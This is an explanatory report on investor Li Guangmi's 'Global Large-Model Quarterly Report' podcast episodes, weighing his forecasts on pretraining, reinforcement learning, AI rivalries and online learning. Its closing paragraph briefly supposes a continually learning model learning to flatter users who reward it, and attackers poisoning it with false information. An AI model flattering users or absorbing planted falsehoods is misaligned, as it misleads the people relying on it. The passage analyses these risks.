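# Li Guangmi's "Global Large-Model Quarterly Report" podcasts with Zhang Xiaojun

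## The podcast series, its two speakers and its audience

The "Global Large-Model Quarterly Report" (全球大模型季报) is a numbered series of conversations on a Chinese business podcast. In it, the investor Li Guangmi (李广密) and the journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) discuss what has changed at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Despite the title, the episodes appear at irregular intervals, and the series reached its ninth in April 2026. Li also uses the episodes to make forecasts, which over the years have included the industry's turn to reinforcement learning and the commercial importance of AI that writes code.

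Zhang's show, 张小珺商业访谈录 ("Zhang Xiaojun's Business Interviews"), began on 29 April 2022. According to its own description, reproduced in Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, its conversations last two to seven hours. Zhang is a financial journalist who covers Chinese technology companies, AI and venture capital. According to the same description, she has won 13 journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia each year from 2022 to 2024, and she founded the studio that makes the show, 语言即世界 ("Language Is World").

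Li joined the technology team of the venture capital firm Sequoia China after graduating in 2015 and founded Shixiang (拾象科技) in late 2019, according to F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an investor-database profile from September 2026. Shixiang buys stakes in large private technology companies, usually at a late stage and often from existing shareholders. It also runs a research outlet, Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), which has published nearly 200 long reports and has its own podcast. The firm has between 11 and 50 staff, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and some people in Silicon Valley.

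### The episodes

Public information about the series is incomplete. The table lists the numbered episodes and their place in Zhang's overall numbering. A dash marks missing information.

| Quarterly report | Show no. | Date | Title, translated | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | — | — | — | — |
| 4 | 73 | Between March and November 2024 | The great shift in the AGI paradigm: with Guangmi, foretelling Strawberry, OpenAI o1 and self-play RL | Citation in an academic report |
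| 5–7 | — | — | — | — |
| Probably 8 | 127 | 24 December 2025 | Year-end quarterly report: with Guangmi, foretelling an AI War, two alliances and a third paradigm, Online Learning | Catalogue entry with machine-made topic list |
| 9 | — | April 2026 | — | — |

The entry for the year-end episode comes from StationLM's catalogue of *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, which includes software-written analyses of some episodes. The episode's title has no series number, but it is presumably the eighth, since the ninth followed in April. Exact running times are missing for all the episodes, so this report gives only the show's general range of two to seven hours.

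There is no sign of a tenth quarterly report. The three newest episodes that Pod Engine lists, dated 3 September, 15 October and 21 October 2026, are interviews with other people, and Li is not among the five recent guests it names. Most of the period from May to August remains unchecked, so a tenth episode may have come out then.

The type of source limits what the rest of this report can establish. For example, a topic list written by software can show that Li and Zhang discussed online learning in December 2025, but not how strongly Li made the point or with what conditions.

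### Five terms

A token is the unit of text that models process and providers charge for. It can be a word, part of a word or, in Chinese, often a single character. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gives an example in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. When asked for the capital of China, a good model can put 99% of its probability on the character "Bei", but in the middle of a novel it spreads the probability much more evenly across possible next tokens.

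In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. In a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tang Jie, founder of the model company Zhipu, said users had complained that its GLM-4.5 could not write a working Plants vs. Zombies game from a single prompt. He said Zhipu's engineers collected many programming environments, in which software can check whether code works, and used those checks as the reward.

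An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files and running code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, which is a problem when people predict a date for it.

### What Li's firm owns

Li discusses companies on the show that his firm, Shixiang, may have invested in, may want to invest in, or competes to invest in. F4 Fund puts Shixiang's assets at $1.5 billion and names four holdings: ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek. The firm's clients are Chinese technology entrepreneurs and internet companies that want exposure to technology abroad. These details come from third-party research based on public reporting, not from the firm's own disclosures, and the four holdings are only a fraction of the more than 20 companies in which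 Shixiang has reportedly invested.

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory known for its openly released models, is the best documented of the four. In June 2026, the National Business Daily reporter 可 (2026), in *DeepSeek或已敲定500亿元首轮融资；星海图联合凯辉基金发起创业伙伴计划*, relayed a STAR Market Daily story about the company's first outside funding round, based on information from several investment firms. According to the story, the round totaled about RMB 50 billion, including about RMB 20 billion from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about RMB 10 billion from Tencent and about RMB 1.5 billion (some $210 million) from Shixiang.

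That is 3% of the round. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that investors valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, which would give Shixiang roughly 0.4% of the company. The investment is still large for Shixiang, at about a seventh of the assets that F4 Fund reports, unless the money came from a vehicle raised for this deal.

澎湃新闻's *融资消息曝光后DeepSeek上线识图模式，但认不出梁文锋* (2026) has the same figures as the report but takes them from earlier coverage, so it adds little independent support. Its reporter did check one point with DeepSeek insiders, who said it was broadly true that Liang's main demand was that investors neither poach his staff nor encourage them to start companies. *虚构的百亿份额* (邹 and 刘, 2026), an investigation for the magazine Caijing, found that some supposed DeepSeek backers had publicized their fundraising but never received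 an allocation. Nothing ties Shixiang to that behaviour, but it makes being listed as an investor weaker evidence than usual. The stake is therefore best described as "reported" until DeepSeek or Shixiang confirms it.

DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, two months after the ninth quarterly report. Shixiang therefore cannot have acquired its reported stake before any of the nine episodes, although Li could have been hoping for one. A conflict of interest is harder to rule out for ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, because F4 Fund gives no purchase date. Any praise of ByteDance in the series may have come from a shareholder.

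The terms of the DeepSeek deal also affect an investor's incentive to promote the company. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reports that outside investors other than the state AI fund get no votes or board seats and must hold for five years, though it notes that the terms lack official confirmation. An investor locked in until 2031 cannot talk up the price and sell next month, but still gains if optimism helps the company raise more money at a higher price, as it has done. In late October 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* relayed reports of a second round of RMB 105.5 billion at a valuation of RMB 615.5 billion, or about $92 billion. Part of the increase in valuation since June is the new cash.

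According to F4 Fund's summary, the August 2025 quarterly review from Li's firm, Shixiang, covered how the laboratories' technical plans were diverging and what protects an AI product from competitors besides technology. It also included a model "global AGI portfolio", a suggested allocation across companies for someone who expects AGI to be the main event in markets. The companies Li has discussed in this framework include Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. F4 Fund treats that as commentary and does not count Anthropic among Shixiang's confirmed positions, which seems right because a firm can publish a model portfolio without owning everything in it. The portfolio is still useful for checking Li's judgement, since a dated allocation is harder to reinterpret later than a remark in a four-hour conversation.

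Li has a conflict of interest that favors optimism about AI progress. Shixiang's stated thesis is that intelligence is the most important variable of this technology cycle. Clients who share that belief are more likely to give it money, and it would be bad for business if Li spent several episodes saying that progress had stalled. There is still a case for listening to him, because he has people in Silicon Valley, his clients include Chinese internet companies, and founders sit down with him. An investor also loses money by misreading the field, while most commentators do not. Li is well placed to know what researchers are currently excited about, but his opinions on how large the market will be or which laboratory will win are hard to separate from his financial interest.

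### Access: the Yang Zhilin interview and the AGI-Next panel

One example of this access is a long interview with Yang Zhilin that Overseas Unicorn published on 21 February 2024 and ChinaTalk later translated into English. The credits list the interviewers as "Tianyi, Penny, and Guangmi". They told Yang they estimated that OpenAI had at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for training its next model, and they pressed him on whether synthetic data could relieve a shortage of human-written text.

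Yang's answers were unusually specific. He said AI so far was a box with a power cable and a data cable, and the next generation would have to unplug the data cable and improve on electricity alone. He thought that by 2026 models might use far more computing power to produce output than to train, with much of that output serving as new training data. This is close to self-play, in which a system improves by working against copies of itself. Li's fourth quarterly report, later that year, has self-play in its title. Many people in the field were saying similar things, so Yang's answers don't establish that he was Li's source, but they show the kind of conversation Li was having before he made his forecasts.

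The second event was AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu co-hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. DeepSeek did not send anyone. Li moderated the panel, which consisted of Tang Jie; Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models; Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent; and the computer scientist Yang Qiang.

The transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* shows Li steering the discussion towards the themes of his podcast. Seventeen days after the year-end episode, which had "third paradigm" in its title, he told the panel that after pretraining and reinforcement learning, people were now talking about self-learning, and he asked Yao what the third paradigm might be. Yao replied that self-learning was already happening and looked more like gradual evolution than a sudden leap. Lin thought reinforcement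 learning was still at an early stage because nobody had yet scaled it up fully. Only Tang firmly expected a paradigm shift in 2026, mainly because spending another one or two billion dollars on scale was producing too little improvement.

Li also asked whether agents could do one to two weeks' worth of human work by the end of the year. Yao changed the subject slightly, saying that even if models stopped improving, deploying them better inside companies could bring returns of ten or a hundred times. This evidence suggests that Li can set the agenda for some of the most senior model builders in China, but the transcript contains no example of them changing their minds because of him.

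### How many people listen

There is little hard data on the size of the show's audience. Pod Engine counts 17 ratings on Apple Podcasts and 33 on Spotify, but these are a poor measure of a Chinese audience because the Apple count covers only the American store, Spotify does not operate in mainland China, and most listeners never leave a rating. Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), a Chinese podcast app, is the natural platform for a show like this, but Pod Engine leaves it out of its reach figures.

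A Fudan University team led by 李 worked with the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou for a year and surveyed 1,540 podcast hosts for *对话的力量* (2025). The study has no play or subscriber count for Zhang's show, but it gives figures for podcasts on the app in general. The median show had 189 subscribers, and only 2.14% of hosts had more than 50,000. Episodes that the app's editors picked for its front page in 2024 averaged 46,806 plays. One of the country's largest podcasts can therefore have an audience that would be modest for a video channel. The audience is attentive, however, with 61.5% of users finishing an episode, and knowledge workers make up 45% of the app's listeners. Xiaoyuzhou supplied the study's data and has an interest in making podcasts look important.

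The same study offers a better clue to the show's standing. Its chapter on AI examines podcast discussion of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and cites 15 episodes. Three of them are Zhang's: interviews with Yang Zhilin and with Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, and Li's fourth quarterly report. The researchers took only one observation from Li, that the technical architecture of video generation had not yet settled. They used Zhang's show more than once to learn what the Chinese industry was saying, but only one of the three episodes featured Li.

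The evidence shows at most that Li is well known among the people who build and fund Chinese AI. The size of his wider audience is unknown. The podcast has published 161 episodes, many with founders far better known than Li, so its overall reach does not indicate how many people follow the quarterly reports. The circulation of the AGI-Next transcript does not indicate this either, because readers came for the heads of the model companies. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) posted that transcript in Chinese, and ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs published it in English.

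### How to judge a prediction

Both episode titles in the table use the verb 预言 ("to foretell"), so it is fair to judge the series by its predictions. A claim by Li counts as a prediction if the episode predates the event and some outcome would have made the claim false.

A title that "foretells" o1 is not enough to meet the first condition. OpenAI announced o1 under that name on 12 September 2024, so the title was written or reworded after the announcement and cannot by itself show what Li knew when he and Zhang recorded. The second condition excludes a lot of ordinary commentary. For example, the claim that video generation had no settled architecture in 2024 may have been a good description of the field at the time, but it was not a forecast that later events could contradict.

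Each claim about the future then gets one of five verdicts. "Borne out" means that the event happened substantially as Li described it and within any period he gave. "Partly borne out" means that he got the direction right but the date, size or company wrong. A claim is "wrong" only if its deadline has passed or events have ruled it out. It is "too vague" if almost any outcome would fit it, and "not yet due" if its date is still ahead. If the only source for a claim is a machine-made summary, the verdict applies to the gist, because the summary may have left out a "probably" that Li said.

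## The first five episodes: from pretraining to reinforcement learning

No free show notes or transcripts of the first three quarterly reports have turned up, although Pod Engine has transcripts of 101 of the show's 161 episodes, which paying users can read in full. Only summaries, apparently machine-made, are available for the fourth and fifth reports.

### The fourth episode and the release of o1

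In the fourth quarterly report, Li argued that scaling up the pretraining of language models might be reaching a limit, and that several laboratories had shifted their focus to self-play RL. He also discussed improving models by making them multimodal, so that they handle images, sound and video as well as text, and by building clusters of 100,000 chips.

Whether any of this was a forecast depends on whether Li spoke before OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024, when it was already the 13th in China, the date Wenxuecity (2024) gives. The episode came out between March and November of that year, and its title doesn't show whether Li spoke before the release.

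Cage and hanbo, two researchers at Li's firm 拾象 (Shixiang), wrote an article saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen self-play RL for their next generation of models. They described OpenAI's next model as still to come and compared existing models up to September, which dates the article to the last days before o1. Li did not write it, but it shows that people at his firm held this view before the release.

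They had some evidence to go on, since outsiders had been calling the model "Strawberry" for some time. The claim that laboratories *had moved* was also about the present, so it suggests that Shixiang had good information rather than foresight. The same article also named Claude 3.5 Opus, alongside OpenAI's next model, as the most important event of the coming period, but Anthropic never released a model under that name.

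Li's broader claim about where the field was going can still be tested as a prediction, whether or not he anticipated o1. Even if he recorded the episode as late as November 2024, that was about two months before DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and before reinforcement learning spread through the industry in 2025.

### What a limit to pretraining would mean

Researchers describe progress in pretraining with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many training runs. A simple version is

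L = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the amount of computation used in training. L∞ is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove, since even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word of a new novel. The remaining part, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. The constants a and b come from the data, and b determines how quickly the reducible error falls as C grows.

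Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Further increases look like this:

| Training compute | Reducible error left |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| about 1,000,000× | 50% |

Each tenfold increase costs far more than the one before and removes slightly less error. Returns to pretraining therefore diminish from the first run, so diminishing returns do not necessarily mean that a laboratory has reached a limit. Pretraining would reach a limit in a stronger sense only if the loss came close to L∞, developers ran out of text or money, or a lower loss stopped making models more useful. The gist of the episode does not show which of these Li meant.

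This also means that a larger cluster is a separate route on his list only if the laboratory uses the chips for something other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips has ten times the compute of one with 10,000 of the same chips running for the same time, so a laboratory that spends it all on pretraining moves one row down the table and is betting that pretraining still works.

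Cage and hanbo, researchers at Shixiang (拾象), thought GPT-4o understood images better than its rivals but saw no jump in general intelligence from combining different kinds of data. They thought video was so noisy that mixing it with text under the existing architecture had added little. The brokerage 东吴证券 (2026) later viewed the multimodal approach more favorably, attributing the clear advance of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to an architecture that was multimodal from the start and to Google's own chips.

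### Self-play in AlphaZero

The standard example of self-play comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in Seoul in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and became much stronger, as Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on both, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*. The team then built AlphaZero, which also reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi.

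AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to bring its first guesses closer to the moves selected by the search and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

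This works so well because the opponent improves at exactly the same rate as the player, so the games stay hard enough to learn from without anyone choosing suitable practice material. The rules also determine the correct result of every game with no extra work.

Most uses of language lack that second ingredient, since no rulebook decides whether an essay is good. Mathematics and programming come closer, because software can often check a final answer or run the code. They were also the fields where o1 did best. According to Wenxuecity, it placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad and reached the 89th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) found the preview version strong across a wider range of tasks, including radiology and chip design, though with weaknesses on some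 simpler problems.

OpenAI did not publish the full method behind o1, so it is unclear whether it used self-play. The Alibaba engineer 曹 (2024), in *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, called o1 a self-play RL model without hesitation, but he was reconstructing the technique from outside. His firmer evidence was OpenAI's statement that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning. He described two new scaling laws, one for compute during training and the other for compute spent while answering, but neither requires self-play. Wenxuecity also relayed the view that o1 probably did not use Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero relies on. Chinese commentators in September 2024 seem to have used "self-play RL" fairly loosely, for almost any method in which a language model learns to reason from rewards.

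### The method that DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI, explained how it had trained the model. The central technique was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer by a fixed procedure, such as comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* points out that earlier ways of refining a pretrained model depended on people writing good answers or ranking the model's answers, which is expensive. Automatic checks let a laboratory train on far more examples, so it can put much more compute into this stage.

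DeepSeek turned the checks into a training signal with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the others, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Say the model gives four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. Many earlier methods needed a second model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

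If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Someone therefore has to find questions of roughly the right difficulty, whereas AlphaZero's opponent provides that difficulty automatically.

This is why R1's training was not self-play in the strict sense. GRPO compares the four answers from the same model with one another, but no copy of the model tries to make the task harder for another copy. The questions and the means of checking the answers also come from outside the model.

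Self-play has been tried with language models. Raschka lists *Absolute Zero*, a May 2025 paper whose title describes self-play reasoning with "Zero Data". *SPELL*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, used a single model to write questions about long documents, answer them and check the answers, without human labels. The model did the checking because string matching is a poor test when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *SPELL* was an attempt to move beyond the dependence on mathematics and code, but it came after the big shift of 2025 and did not drive it.

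### The verdict on reinforcement learning

Li's claim about reinforcement learning (RL) was partly right, in that he had the direction right. By June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credited RL with the rapid progress of reasoning models, including on tests of practical software engineering, where scores were rising as costs fell. But Li had named self-play as the method, and the best-documented method was a different one. A listener who took "self-play" literally would have expected models to set their own problems, and might have underrated the value of large collections of problems with checkable answers.

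The episode's title calls the change a great paradigm shift, but Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, called o1 an upgrade in an interview that 扬帆出海 carried soon after the model's release. He said that language models had learned to think fast, that reinforcement learning was teaching them to think slowly, and that the two would eventually merge. Wang's description has held up better, because R1 began as a pretrained model. Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have had little to reward, since a model gets no reward if it never produces a right answer.

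The two stages are also hard to compare on one scale. Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers define scaling laws completely differently for pretraining and RL. The pretraining formula above predicts the error in guessing text, whereas RL researchers usually measure how many tasks the model gets right. So smooth gains from RL compute do not by themselves show that pretraining had become the worse investment.

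### The verdict on the pretraining limit

Commentators shared Li's doubts about pretraining for more than a year after the episode. The introduction to Wang's interview in 扬帆出海 treated the bottleneck in pretraining as a fact. Bank of China (2025) wrote in October 2025 that the marginal benefit of investing in pretraining was falling and that larger models alone could not keep bringing gains. In January 2026 东吴证券 blamed the disappointing reception of GPT-5 on OpenAI's lack of a breakthrough in large-scale pretraining since GPT-4o, which had left the company relying mainly on later stages of training. The brokerage added that the scaling law still held, as long as better algorithms accompanied the increase in scale.

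These were outsiders' judgments based on finished products, and a disappointing product is weak evidence about pretraining loss. They also described diminishing returns, which the scaling law predicts at every model size, rather than a point beyond which more compute stops helping.

Li's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching a limit is too vague to mark right or wrong, because its gist includes neither a date nor the kind of limit he meant. If he meant that scaling up the methods of 2024 would bring disappointing returns for a while, the bank and the brokerage both came to agree with him. Neither supports the idea of a lasting limit, since even 东吴证券 expected scale to keep bringing gains alongside better algorithms.

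### Openings for Chinese companies

In the fourth episode, Li also talked about the weaknesses of Chinese AI companies and the openings available to them. Without the specifics of what he said, we can't judge whether he was right. Reinforcement learning did turn out to be an opening, at least for DeepSeek. Its main RL run for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, took about 100,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips would supply in an hour. A company that already had a strong pretrained model could therefore do important RL work without owning the largest cluster.

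In January 2026, people still disagreed about how far this had closed the gap with American companies. 东吴证券 put the gap at six to nine months and thought it had shrunk. According to Geopolitechs, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at the AGI-Next summit, where Li was a moderator, that the gap might not have narrowed at all, despite the enthusiasm for China's openly released models. Tang had more direct knowledge of model building than the brokers did, and less reason to flatter the Chinese industry than most people at the summit.

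Six months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased. That is a strong claim to base on one kind of programming, but the result would be hard to reconcile with a view that Chinese firms were permanently stuck.

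### The fifth episode: a contest to be "the next Google"

In the fifth quarterly report, Li turned from how laboratories train models to what they would sell. His forecasts covered 2025 and 2026, so he presumably recorded the episode around the end of 2024. He predicted that ChatGPT, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Doubao and Kimi would all end up competing to become "the next Google".

It was an odd group to put in one race. Perplexity was already a search product, and ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi were general chatbots. Elon Musk's xAI had a chatbot tied to a social network, while Anthropic was putting much of its effort into reasoning and code. For Li to be right, all six had to end up competing for the everyday questions and tasks that people took to a search engine. (Shixiang reportedly owns shares in ByteDance.)

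Some early evidence suggested that people would change their habits. Cage and hanbo at 拾象 cited a survey of more than 1,000 consumers by the research firm ISI. Between June and August 2024, the share who named Google as their preferred search engine fell from 80% to 74%, while ChatGPT's share rose from 1% to 8%. Stated preferences can change much faster than behaviour, though. Google still had more than 91% of the search market, and people used ChatGPT more than Bing or Perplexity but far less than Google.

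Li argued that these products could become so important because context makes models more useful. Context is the information a model has available when it answers, such as earlier conversations, documents or a calendar. Without information about the user, a model asked to "find a good time for the trip" can offer only general advice. With the user's calendar and travel history, it can propose actual dates without being any more intelligent.

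In 2024 the products were beginning to work this way. ChatGPT's memory feature condensed what a user had told it into short notes and added them to the model's instructions. Cage and hanbo thought OpenAI might use Rockset, a database company it bought in June 2024, to index each user's whole chat history as well as the wider internet. If Li was right about context, a company with such an index would have an advantage that a rival could not overcome just by training a better model, because users who switched would have to start again. It would also matter a great deal whether users could take their history with them and whether they trusted the company with it.

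The comparison with Google is a weaker guide to profits, since a company could take over Google's role in people's lives without earning anything like its margins. The same Shixiang researchers had argued that AI companies had a much worse business model than internet advertising or software subscriptions, where serving one more user costs almost nothing. AI companies struggled to raise prices, and users brought harder tasks as models improved, so the cost of serving them could go up. The companies also had to divide their chips between training and serving customers. Cage and hanbo compared this to managing a shop's inventory, since too much compute in training is like unsold stock, while too little leaves the company without a model good enough to sell. They doubted that the product with the most traffic would create the most value, unless advertising became the final business model.

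Li also made predictions for 2025 and 2026 about coding, agents, product forms and business models. His coding predictions extended a trend that was already visible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, could reliably write more than a hundred lines of code, while the best earlier models managed about 20, according to 拾象. It had also made the code editor Cursor much smoother to use. Wang Xiaochuan, too, had predicted just after o1's release that code would become a core ability of large models. Li's emphasis on coding was well placed, as the programmer Simon Willison later called 2025 the year of coding agents.

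The summaries are enough to judge only that general direction. A forecast that agents will matter in 2025 is much easier to satisfy than one that specifies which tasks they will complete, how reliably, and for how many paying customers. The same is true of forecasts about new product forms and business models.

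## The later episodes: online learning, agents and coding

No source for the sixth or seventh quarterly report has turned up, so this account resumes with the episode of 24 December 2025, which Zhang calls the eighth in her introduction. It runs for 78 minutes, which is short for the show.

StationLM has a machine transcript of this episode. Much of it is meaningless English, but some passages stayed in Chinese and are readable apart from misheard names. These passages are the closest available record of Li's own words from any of the nine episodes. The transcript has no speaker labels, so only the context shows who is talking.

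The Chinese passages also show mistakes in StationLM's summary. It gives Meta's planned capital spending as $1.2 trillion, but the figure in the conversation is 1,200亿, or $120 billion. It also gives ChatGPT 14 million monthly users, presumably a mistake for 1.4 billion (14亿).

### The "AI war" and its two alliances

Li rejected the idea of an AI bubble and called the situation a war. He argued, roughly, that no technology giant can accept losing, and that the losers will have spent their money for nothing. This explains why companies keep spending, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, because giants that all feel forced to invest can easily invest more in total than customers will ever pay back. Li seems to have accepted this in the case of Meta. He said that another top-scoring model would be no more than homework handed in, and that Meta needed a hit on the scale of ChatGPT to justify spending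 $120 billion in a year when it had about $50 billion in cash.

Li saw one alliance forming around Google and another around OpenAI. He expected other companies to unite against whichever company grew stronger, and the top laboratories to take turns in the lead. StationLM's summary lists Anthropic and Meta as secondary players.

The claim about taking turns proved correct, although the pattern already existed. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, counted five changes of the "best" model in November 2025 alone, a month before the episode. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), which uses votes from people comparing two models' answers, found dozens of changes in the rankings over three years. Differences among the top ten were often not statistically significant.

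Li's two-camp picture was less accurate. Willison's five changes were among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so there were already three contenders when Li spoke. By late May 2026, investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s $900B Valuation Beats OpenAI, Claude 4.8 Drops* (2026). The June newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported that OpenAI was losing share to Google and Anthropic. All three had leading models in late 2026. Li was right that OpenAI and Google would stay in contention, but he underrated Anthropic.

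Two analysts at the brokerage 东吴证券, 张 and 张 (2026), divided the industry differently in *海外 AI 年度复盘及财报综述*, grouping OpenAI with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Anthropic with Google and Amazon. This grouping gives Anthropic a bigger role, but Google and Anthropic also compete for the same customers, so it describes business ties better than it predicts who will win. In September 2026 Zhang Xiaojun interviewed the business strategist Zeng Ming (曾鸣), who, according to the episode title on Pod Engine, doubted that either OpenAI or Anthropic would be the big winner of the AI era.

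Li's investment advice was more cautious than his talk of war. He recommended owning a basket of companies, because the lead kept changing and it was hard to tell who would win. That advice has held up better than his ranking. The basket appears to have included Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google, though the percentages are too garbled to use.

### How OpenAI would earn its money

Li named subscriptions, advertising and access to models as sources of income for OpenAI. He estimated, apparently for 2030, that if 10% of users paid $200 a year each, OpenAI would have 400 million subscribers and receive $80 billion a year from them. This implies about four billion users in total.

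He thought 400 million was reasonable because Microsoft Office had 300 to 400 million paying users, but he also pointed out that employers pay for many of them. This weakens the comparison, since most ChatGPT subscribers would have to pay for it themselves. If only 5% paid, the result would be $40 billion. The date for his estimate has not yet arrived, but the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put OpenAI's revenue from all sources in 2025 at about $20 billion.

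In January 2026, less than six weeks after the episode, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in its free and cheapest versions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Cravath. The claim that OpenAI could make money this way is at most partly borne out, because confirming it would take revenue figures. OpenAI was already selling access to its models, so that was not a forecast.

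Li also expected agents to hurt platforms that depend on user traffic. A shopping site can charge sellers for prominent places because people look at the page. If an agent buys the cheapest suitable kettle directly, the site may still make the sale but loses most of what it could charge for placement. In February 2026 Evans found that all the main chatbots had built-in checkouts but very few consumers used them, and he thought agentic shopping did not really exist yet. Li's prediction had no deadline, so it could still come true. The checkouts and advertisements also suggest that the chatbots themselves could become the new traffic platforms.

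### Online learning as the next paradigm

Li defined online learning as models learning by themselves, more efficiently and from less data. He said it was the hottest subject in Silicon Valley, where many people called it continual learning. He thought OpenAI was betting on it, as were Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both founded by former OpenAI leaders. He compared it to nuclear fusion, which would matter enormously if someone got it to work.

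The usual practice today is to fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release. A product can still appear to learn by storing notes, as ChatGPT's memory feature does. The model's answer is then

answer = f(θ, notes, question)

where θ stands for the weights. Only the notes change, and if someone deletes them the model is exactly as it was on release day. In online learning the weights themselves change with each new piece of experience x:

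θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ; x)

Here L is the model's error on x, ∇L is how that error changes with each weight, and η is the step size. What the model learns from x then affects everything it does, without it having to look up a note.

Notes work well for a fact or a short rule, such as how one office files its travel expenses, but less well for a skill that an employee picks up through many small corrections and couldn't write down. In his slides *Agent 的两朵乌云*, Bojie Li (2025), chief scientist of the agent company Pine AI, similarly complained that agents start every task from zero. He listed further training, learning from context and external storage as the available ways to learn from experience. External storage can include tools that an agent writes for its own later use.

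Changing the weights is hard partly because training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose one weight w serves two tasks, with an error of (w − 1)² on the old task and (w + 1)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1, where the old error is zero. Training only on the new task then moves w to −1, where the new error is zero but the old error is 4. Training on both equally would settle at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each. A large model has billions of weights and so has far more ways to fit both tasks, but it forgets for the same reason, which is that updates are calculated only from the new data. Mixing in old data helps, but that data must be stored and trained on again. Lai (2026) still listed catastrophic forgetting among the main bottlenecks for large models in *人工智能大模型及单点技术专题序言*, an editorial in a Chinese automation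 journal.

Li said the new paradigm would first need better infrastructure, including longer context and LoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the roughly 16.8 million in the grid. This is small enough that a company could keep a separate addition for each customer and remove it if something went wrong. However, other customers would not benefit from what the model learned from one customer unless the company merged the additions, and then forgetting would become a problem again.

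Safety is the other difficulty. Developers test a fixed set of weights before release, so if the weights keep changing, the test results soon stop applying. The model may learn to flatter users because they reward it, attackers may deliberately teach it something false, and one customer's private information may turn up in answers to another. A company could test every update and reverse the bad ones, but the model would then be learning in batches rather than continuously.

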